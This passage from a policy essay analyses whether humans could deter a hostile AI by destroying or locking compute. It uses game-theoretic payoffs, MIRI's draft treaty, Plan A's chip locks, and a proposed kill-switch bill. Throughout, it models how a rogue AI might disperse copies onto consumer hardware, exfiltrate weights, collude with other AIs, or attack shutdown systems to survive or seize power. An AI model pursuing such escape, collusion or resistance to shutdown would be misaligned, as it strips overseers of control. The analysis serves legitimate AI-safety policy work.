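|---|---|---|
| R = 5 | 33.5 | 52.5 |
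| R = 30 | 51 | 65 |

If trade yields 60, either change alone leaves the AI better off trading, but both together make seizure the better choice. An estimate based only on how much hardware would survive, or only on a strike's chance of success, would not show this.

The chance d also depends on whether people would carry out the threat. If there is a 90% chance that they would act and an 80% chance that the action would work, d is 0.72. If they had to shut down hundreds of sites that also serve hospitals and banks, the chance that they would act might drop to 60%. Then d would fall to 0.48, even if the action were just as likely to work.

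Denial doesn't have to be certain to affect a hostile AI's choice, however. Salib and Goldstein argue that a global off-switch for AI, which critics have dismissed as infeasible, would make conflict less attractive to an AI even if the switch worked only some of the time.

### Survival and keeping the prize

The number of surviving chips is not enough to determine R. An AI that tries to seize power stations, factories and money but ends up on scattered machines has survived but failed to achieve its goal. It has also lost its trading partners, who are now looking for it.

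Suppose the AI values only the amount of compute it controls, and a successful seizure would give it all 20 million H100-equivalents, worth 100. The 56,000 it keeps in the worked example are then worth about 0.3, so R is about 0.3. With T at 60, people need only a 40% chance of successful denial, almost the same as if they could destroy everything. Even if the AI kept all 5.6 million surviving H100-equivalents, R would be 28 and people would need a 56% chance. Denial can therefore deter an AI even when people cannot eliminate it.

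An AI that mainly wanted to go on existing would lose much less from denial. A few copies might satisfy it almost as well as a million, so R would be close to V. But trade could also satisfy it if people allowed it to keep running, so T would be close to V as well, and the AI would have little reason to seize anything. If V is 100, T is 99 and R is 98, people need a better than 50% chance of successful denial to deter it.

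R also includes whatever the AI could win back later. Suppose it expects a 30% chance of regaining everything in five years, and values a gain that far off at 80% of an immediate one. That prospect is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24, which raises the necessary chance from 40% to 53%. A patient AI is harder to deter in this respect, although it also values a long series of trades more.

A strike can also partly succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it fails, a 40% chance that it leaves the AI with 30, and a 10% chance that it leaves nothing. Seizure is then worth 50 + 12 + 0 = 62, slightly more than a T of 60. The formula still works if R is the average of what the AI would keep across the successful cases, which is 24 here.

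People could also threaten to reduce the value of the prize. Salib and Goldstein compare this to retreating armies burning their own crops, and suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. They argue that this would harm an AI more than people, whose ordinary computing mostly uses other chips. If the loss of chip production reduced V from 100 to 80, people would need only a 25% chance of success with R at zero, or 50% with R at 40. Unlike a strike on data centres, the threat would remain largely effective against a dispersed AI, because scattering copies doesn't protect chip factories. But a false alarm could do enormous damage, and a hostile AI would have a strong reason to disable the system first.

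### Treating trade as a bargain

So far T has been fixed, but people can choose how much to offer. This matters because both sides lose something by fighting. The political scientist James Fearon shows in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that there are therefore always settlements both sides prefer to war, provided they agree on the odds, don't enjoy gambling and can divide whatever is at stake. Suppose two sides are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth an average of $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

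The same reasoning applies to a hostile AI. Suppose the AI and people are dividing 100, and people would keep 50 if denial succeeded and nothing if it failed. When the AI is concentrated, with d at 0.7 and R at 5, it will accept any offer above 33.5. War is worth 35 to people, so they will concede up to 65. When the AI is dispersed, with d at 0.5 and R at 30, it will accept only offers above 65, and people will concede up to 75.

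Dispersal therefore doesn't make war inevitable, but people would have to concede more to keep the peace. It also narrows the range of possible deals from about 31 to 10, because a war would destroy less, leaving the two sides less to save by avoiding it.

Fearon then asks why sides that could reach a deal sometimes fight anyway. One explanation is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. An AI knows more than people do about where its copies are, and people know more about their plans for a strike. Suppose the AI is dispersed but people believe it is concentrated. They will offer at most 65, but it will accept only more than 65, so no deal is possible. The AI could claim to have hidden copies, but it would claim this even if it had none, and proving the claim might help people find them.

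Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree unusually often about their odds of winning a war, because they have no earlier war between them to learn from and nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. People may also assume that AI will always obey, and so never consider a bargain.

Fearon's other main explanation is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose an AI is concentrated now but people expect it to be dispersed within a year. The two sides could settle today for 50, but next year the AI could demand more than 65. Goldstein warns about this kind of power shift. Fearon adds that the declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Large first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals further.

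Trade could make this problem worse. If people paid the AI in compute that it could keep anywhere, each payment would add to its residual capacity. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to improve themselves or to copy themselves without oversight. Fearon notes that a rising side may accept limits on its strength to avoid attack, so an AI might agree to such terms, but it would have trouble proving that it had no other copies.

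### Several AIs with unequal exposure

The model also treats the hostile AI as a single opponent. Salib and Goldstein do the same, arguing that copies with identical goals would act together and that the first human-level AI might crowd out investment in others. The first argument is reasonable for exact copies that share goals, since they wouldn't care which of them survived. The second looks doubtful because Epoch AI finds that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Several AIs from different developers could be capable enough to matter at the same time, and a strike would threaten some much more than others.

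Suppose one AI's weights exist only in a laboratory, while another AI's developer has already published its weights. Each AI would get a payoff of 100 from a successful joint seizure and 60 from trade, and denial has a 50% chance of success. If denial succeeds, the laboratory AI keeps 5 and the published AI keeps 40. Attempting seizure is then worth an average of 52.5 to the laboratory AI, which would rather trade, and 70 to the published AI, which would rather fight.

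The published AI may not be able to fight alone. If it is several months behind the laboratory AI, denial deters the stronger partner. That is good for people, because the laboratory AI could contribute more to an attack and also has more to lose.

But the published AI could persuade the laboratory AI to join by offering it a share of the gains. If it gave up 17 of the 100 it would get from victory, seizure would be worth 61 to the laboratory AI and 61.5 to the published one, and both would prefer seizure to trade. It could also promise to pursue the laboratory AI's goals if a strike destroyed that AI. At a 50% chance of denial, the laboratory AI would join once this promise raised its R from 5 to more than 20.

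Either offer depends on trust, because the published AI might no longer need its partner after a victory, and a successful strike would leave no partner to enforce the promise. The forum post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments to one another that people can't. If so, unequal exposure would do little to divide them. If not, people could exploit it by offering the laboratory AI more to stay out, or to help find its partner's copies.

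The laboratory AI may also get less from trade. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company has a strong incentive to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. A published model largely avoids this threat. If the prospect of replacement reduced the laboratory AI's T to 30, people would need a 74% chance of success to deter it, even though it would keep almost nothing after a strike. The laboratory AI could then be more willing to fight than the published model, despite being easier to destroy. A better offer from people would have to include protection from replacement, which the AI's owner would have commercial reasons to refuse.

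## Judging proposals to keep compute and weights concentrated

Dispersal helps a hostile AI in two ways, and a policy that kept chips and weights in a few known places would counter both. The two most detailed proposals would both start with an agreement between the United States and China. Both were designed more with racing companies and governments in mind than an AI already at large, so their rules could serve that purpose and still leave a hostile AI with a lot of hardware.

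### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) together outside a monitored site.

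At full rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of a small cluster could therefore run experiments but could hardly break the ban alone. The ban is strict, since Meta used 38 times the 10^24 FLOP limit to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

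If all this worked, almost every data-centre AI chip would be in a place that some government could switch off. But existing models could keep running, and published weights would stay on people's disks. Most gaming cards would also fall outside the hardware limit, since it takes about 80 RTX 5090s to match the speed of 16 H100s. The draft largely leaves a technical body to decide what counts as an AI chip. Small clusters working together over the internet could also get around the limit, because each could be legal by itself. INTELLECT-1, for example, ran on servers with eight H100s each.

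Better algorithms would also make a fixed limit on training compute less effective. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, then in about two and a half years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^26 today. At 2.5-fold a year, this would take five years. The agreement therefore restricts research as well. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods. These research controls are the most intrusive parts of the agreement, and the training limits wouldn't last without them, but they would do little about a hostile AI that carried out its own research.

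Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a small secret project becomes more dangerous during a halt, when everyone else has stopped. The same is true of a hostile AI improving itself on scattered machines, because even slow progress would eventually overtake people who made none. Scher and colleagues could reply that a halt gives people time to make AI safe, and that a hostile AI cut off from new human research would advance very slowly. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient today but would work less well as AI advances, and they accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

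### Tracking and locking chips under Plan A

Kokotajlo's group published its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In this year-by-year scenario, the two governments hold AI at about the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and allow superintelligence only around 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the hardware rules. Only licensed customers could buy new AI chips. Each government would trace existing chips through customer records and move them to data centres that the other country could audit.

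The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. Kokotajlo also says that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which is a judgement about which hardware matters for building better AI. Both figures are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that the 99 listed sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, because governments can demand records that Epoch can't see.

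Still, 98.5% looks optimistic, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled into China alone by the end of 2025 amount to about 1.9% of today's stock. The Chinese government could probably find many of them, but Kokotajlo worries that it may not know where they all are, in which case it couldn't prove its good faith even if it wanted a deal. He therefore favors either enforcing export controls properly or repealing them.

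In the worked example above, 80% of the compute was in targetable sites and the AI could run 7,000 copies after a strike. If tracking raised that share to 98.5% and the strike still destroyed nine-tenths of the chips there, about 2,800 copies would remain. If people could stop every chip at those sites, only 375 copies would remain. Tracking therefore helps much more when people can also reliably switch off the chips they find.

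Plan A proposes a lock on each new chip. An American chip would need a regular code from China to keep working, and a Chinese chip would need one from the United States. Eventually either government could halt any of the chips. To stop hundreds of data centres today, people would have to reach each one, but with locks they would only have to stop sending the codes. The lock also stays with the chip when it is moved, so it would work on dispersed data-centre hardware.

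The locks would cover only new chips, but at the current growth rate these would make up 85% of the stock within two years. The proposal would then depend on the locks being secure, since a hostile AI would have strong reason to attack them or the systems that issue the codes.

Plan A would also keep weights in place. Data centres would limit outgoing data so tightly that copying out a model would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. A site could send out only about eight kilobytes a second, or roughly 2,000 tokens of text per second, if copying a five-terabyte file is to take 20 years. That might be enough for a research site, but a data centre serving millions of customers has to send far more, so it would need some way to tell ordinary answers from pieces of the weights.

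The direct costs look modest. The verification equipment would cost several billion dollars at first and then add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Epoch AI puts that price at $38 billion per gigawatt, so the equipment would add $38 million to $380 million per gigawatt. Astral Codex Ten compares the rules to those for prescription drugs such as Xanax, and notes that the American government already imposes some of them. In January 2026 the government began requiring chip makers to check the identity and physical security of certain customers, as part of a policy that allowed some chip sales to China.

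### Consumer chips under Plan A

Plan A leaves existing phones and home computers alone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the group's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Nobody could arrange that in secret. Governments would act if production of consumer hardware approached about twice its present level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. They would either cap production with tradable permits or have makers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

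That is a reasonable answer to the danger of a successor, but not to a hostile AI that only needs to keep running. The 100,000 gaming cards that could run about 200,000 small agents are less than 0.1% of the cards in the world. A chip redesigned to prevent training might still run a finished model. Plan A would therefore make it harder for a hostile AI to improve itself on consumer hardware, but would do little to stop it from surviving there.

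The AI Futures Project has seen this happen in its own war games. Kokotajlo says the group has run about 100, and three or four ended in much the same way. Governments had shut down most data centres, one or two governments were running secret projects on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was moving between collections of laptops to escape the police. The AI had too little compute for serious research and needed human allies, but it was the smartest mind on the planet, and Kokotajlo wouldn't bet heavily against it. The players ran out of time before anyone won. Such games reflect what their designers and players consider plausible, so they are weak evidence about what would happen. But they make it hard to argue that shutting down the large data centres would be enough to stop a rogue AI.

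### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A also uses the locks for mutually assured compute destruction, under which each country could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal. Without this, if the deal collapsed after several years, the world would have far more compute than when the deal began, and a new race to superintelligence could be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. In case the locks failed, the United States would build its new data centres somewhere like Mongolia, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada, so that each could seize or wreck the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland.

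Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates what would happen if nobody carried out the threat. In Plan A compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times faster. So

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ G)

where G is the growth in compute since the deal began. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

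Forethought doubts that the threat would work at that speed. Detecting a violation could take days, which might be longer than the explosion, and the cheating country could copy its weights and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres. Each country would also keep reserve chips in storage, roughly matching what it had before the deal. In 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but if both lost everything except their reserves, it would have only a tenth as much. Carrying out its threat would therefore reduce China's chance of winning the race.

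Forethought considers the most serious objection to be that leaders would refuse to act. A country that punished a cheat by destroying its data centres would lose its own, so the fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear first strike would here prevent the punishment. The threat would also have to cover chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the cheat could quickly rebuild. A government that hesitated for a few days might lose its chance to respond.

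Kokotajlo agrees that the damage would be enormous, and considers that an advantage. If destruction did little harm, countries would threaten it over tariffs, but if it is ruinous they will use it only to stop something they fear even more. Kokotajlo accepts that a country could call the others' bluff, but argues that even then the world would have had several more years to prepare, and the others would have judged the risk too small to justify the destruction. This is a fair defence of Plan A against having no deal, but it doesn't show that the threat is credible, and the others might be wrong to judge the risk small.

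The blogger 1a3orn (2026) adds in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because radar can detect missiles, whereas identifying a dangerous AI project would depend on the judgment of experts who often disagree. A country might also use the switch for unrelated reasons, for instance if it depended less on AI than its rival. Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to give the deal and would welcome a better system for settling disputes.

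Some of these objections weaken when the opponent is a hostile AI. Both governments would want to stop it, so neither would need to fear that the other was using the crisis to get ahead, provided they agreed on who was responsible. And if either could halt all the chips, only one would have to act. If each government had a 70% chance of acting in time, independently of the other, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.3² = 91%. But giving both governments this power also raises the chance of a mistaken shutdown. If each has a 2% chance a year of shutting everything down by mistake, again independently, the chance of at least one such shutdown in ten years is 33%, compared with 18% for a single government.

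Other objections become stronger when the threat is a hostile AI. Copied weights would let it survive, whereas they would only give a cheating country a head start. Chips made before the deal would also remain. If the deal began in 2030, they would probably amount to at least today's 35 million H100-equivalents, ten times what would be left now after a strike that destroyed 90% of the stock. People would have to keep those chips switched off by other means. Leaders' reluctance to act would still matter a great deal. If trade were worth 60 to the AI and defeat were worth nothing, even an off switch that always worked wouldn't deter it if leaders were only 40% likely to use it.

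Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres of a country that broke the treaty, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible to a state, but it would be very dangerous against a hostile AI, which might gain influence over the systems meant to stop it.

Forethought's main alternative is to stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. The world would then have less compute to misuse if the deal broke down, and governments could still allow more hardware later. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that plentiful compute would let developers choose safer designs that run less efficiently. The choice is difficult for preserving the ability to deny a hostile AI its hardware, because limiting hardware would leave less for the AI to use, but better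 software would make each surviving gaming card more useful. Forethought would limit how much gaming cards benefit by favouring algorithms that work well only at large scale.

### Limits on publishing weights and research

Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Governments would only have to regulate the few companies able to train such models, so they wouldn't search anyone's computer. Compliance would be easy to monitor because open-weight models are released publicly. Most leading open-weight models come from China, so a Chinese ban on releasing them would achieve far more than an American ban on using them.

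The harm done by a ban on open-weight models depends on what companies would have released without it. Astral Codex Ten notes that the latest open-weight models cost over $100 million to train, and says companies are unlikely to give away models that cost $10 billion in 2030. If that is right, the ban would do little harm, but it would also do little to help humans deny a hostile AI its hardware.

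Plan A would ban open weights and require companies to publish their research instead. Any company with enough compute could then build a comparable model, and the group predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Astral Codex Ten raises the concern that a government might adopt the ban without the publication requirement, which would concentrate power in a few companies. Kokotajlo has since said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban.

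Publishing research could also make denial harder, because a hostile AI could use the papers to get more from scattered hardware. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thinks researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and favors restricting publication to delay this. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, published papers would help a hostile AI much less. The MIRI agreement is stricter about research than Plan A, and is better on this point if the only aim is to deny a hostile AI a successor.

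### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States could adopt some controls without waiting for China. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut the models down. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

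The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others, for example through a hosted service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Personal, academic and other non-commercial uses are exempt. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and send inspectors to confirm it. Qualifying incidents include sabotage of a shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people, and a model gaining access to its own weights without permission. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, and an appeal wouldn't suspend the order.

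These powers would help most with a closed model whose developer holds every copy. They would make it faster to shut down a hostile AI on its developer's servers. The bill also tells the Secretary to consider slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version, and a graduated response like this could limit the damage to customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that sudden shutdowns worry businesses that depend on these models. Governments would probably be more willing to order a shutdown if backup systems were in place.

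But the order goes to companies, and a company can't switch off copies it doesn't hold. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models might copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch. The bill wouldn't cover somebody running a downloaded model at home. When updating the definitions, the Secretary could consider how a developer makes its weights available, but changing the definitions wouldn't recover weights that had already been published.

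When a company receives an order, the bill also requires it to preserve the model's weights. Investigators would need the weights to find out what went wrong, but keeping them means a shutdown would stop the AI without deleting it. The government can give the order only after determining that an incident has occurred, and by then a hostile AI might have copies elsewhere.

### The case for dispersal

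Many people have good reasons to want compute and weights widely spread. If a few companies or governments control the most capable AI, they can watch what others do with it, refuse to serve them or use it to gain power. 1a3orn objects that Plan A would route nearly all AI use through data centres that governments can monitor. In the scenario's figures, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would be reserved for services guaranteed to keep no record of what users write, while up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee. Kokotajlo replied that a much larger share of compute could have this guarantee, and that surveillance would be worse without the deal because fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about it.

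Concentration also creates single points of failure, as the attack on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed. A system that could halt most of the world's AI chips would be a far more valuable target for both enemy states and a hostile AI. The more that hospitals, banks and power companies relied on AI, the more harm an error or an attack could do.

Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion, hosted models refused to analyse the attack, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2. A model's safeguards may not be able to distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one, and in an emergency a defender may have no time to argue with the provider. This is only one case. Providers could avoid similar ones by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did by giving selected partners access to Mythos Preview, but small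 companies and people in countries without a leading developer might not be approved. According to TechRepublic, nearly 200 American start-ups oppose a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

These arguments are strongest against concentrating control, but the ability to deny a hostile AI its hardware depends more on how many places hold the chips and weights. Control can be shared widely while the hardware stays in a few places. For example, ten companies in several countries could rent chips in the same audited data centres, with independent courts deciding who may shut them down and when. Plan A aims at something like this, although it leaves the rules for settling disputes largely open. This arrangement would address much of the worry about power without dispersing the hardware, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to run a private model at home, and it wouldn't remove the danger of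 a single safeguard failing.

Another approach is to accept that some AI will be dispersed and make society harder to damage. RAND has discussed a resilience strategy called "AGI Rideout", and the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends investing in resilience alongside better monitoring of compute. Resilience lowers V, the value of a successful seizure. Suppose trade is worth 60 to the AI and it would keep 40 after a defeat. If well-defended power grids, banks and factories cut V from 100 to 70, the chance of successful denial needed to make trade the AI's better option falls from just over 67% to just over 33%. Resilience would also make people more willing to shut down data centres, because they could manage without them for longer. It is slow and expensive to build, but it works even if people can't find any copies of the AI.

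### Published weights and future models

Whether people can still apply these measures depends largely on whether a model's weights are already public.

| Measure | Weights already published | Future models |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights | Doesn't affect existing copies | Could leave all copies with the developer, if its security holds |
| Limits on training | Could prevent large-scale retraining in monitored sites | Could prevent stronger models |
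| Shutdown duties for companies | Stop commercial hosting by the companies covered | Could stop the model while the developer controls every copy |
| Chip tracking and locks | Limit running at scale, except on older and consumer chips | The same |
| Resilience | Reduces the harm from any surviving copy | The same |

Once a model's weights are published, people can't take them back, but they can still control the hardware and prepare for attacks. Hosting sites could delete their copies, but this would only slow new downloads. The best remaining hope is that the model becomes obsolete, as the leaked LLaMA did. Obsolescence helps only while defenders have something better, so a complete halt to AI progress would keep the last published models dangerous for longer.

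A ban on publishing model weights would do more the earlier it began, because the strongest model already published would stay in circulation. Open-weight models should match Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends hold, according to Astral Codex Ten. A ban that began in 2030 would leave several more years of releases permanently available. Chip locks are less urgent in one respect, because as the total stock grows, unlocked chips soon make up a smaller share of it. But each year of delay still adds millions of H100-equivalents that would never have a lock.
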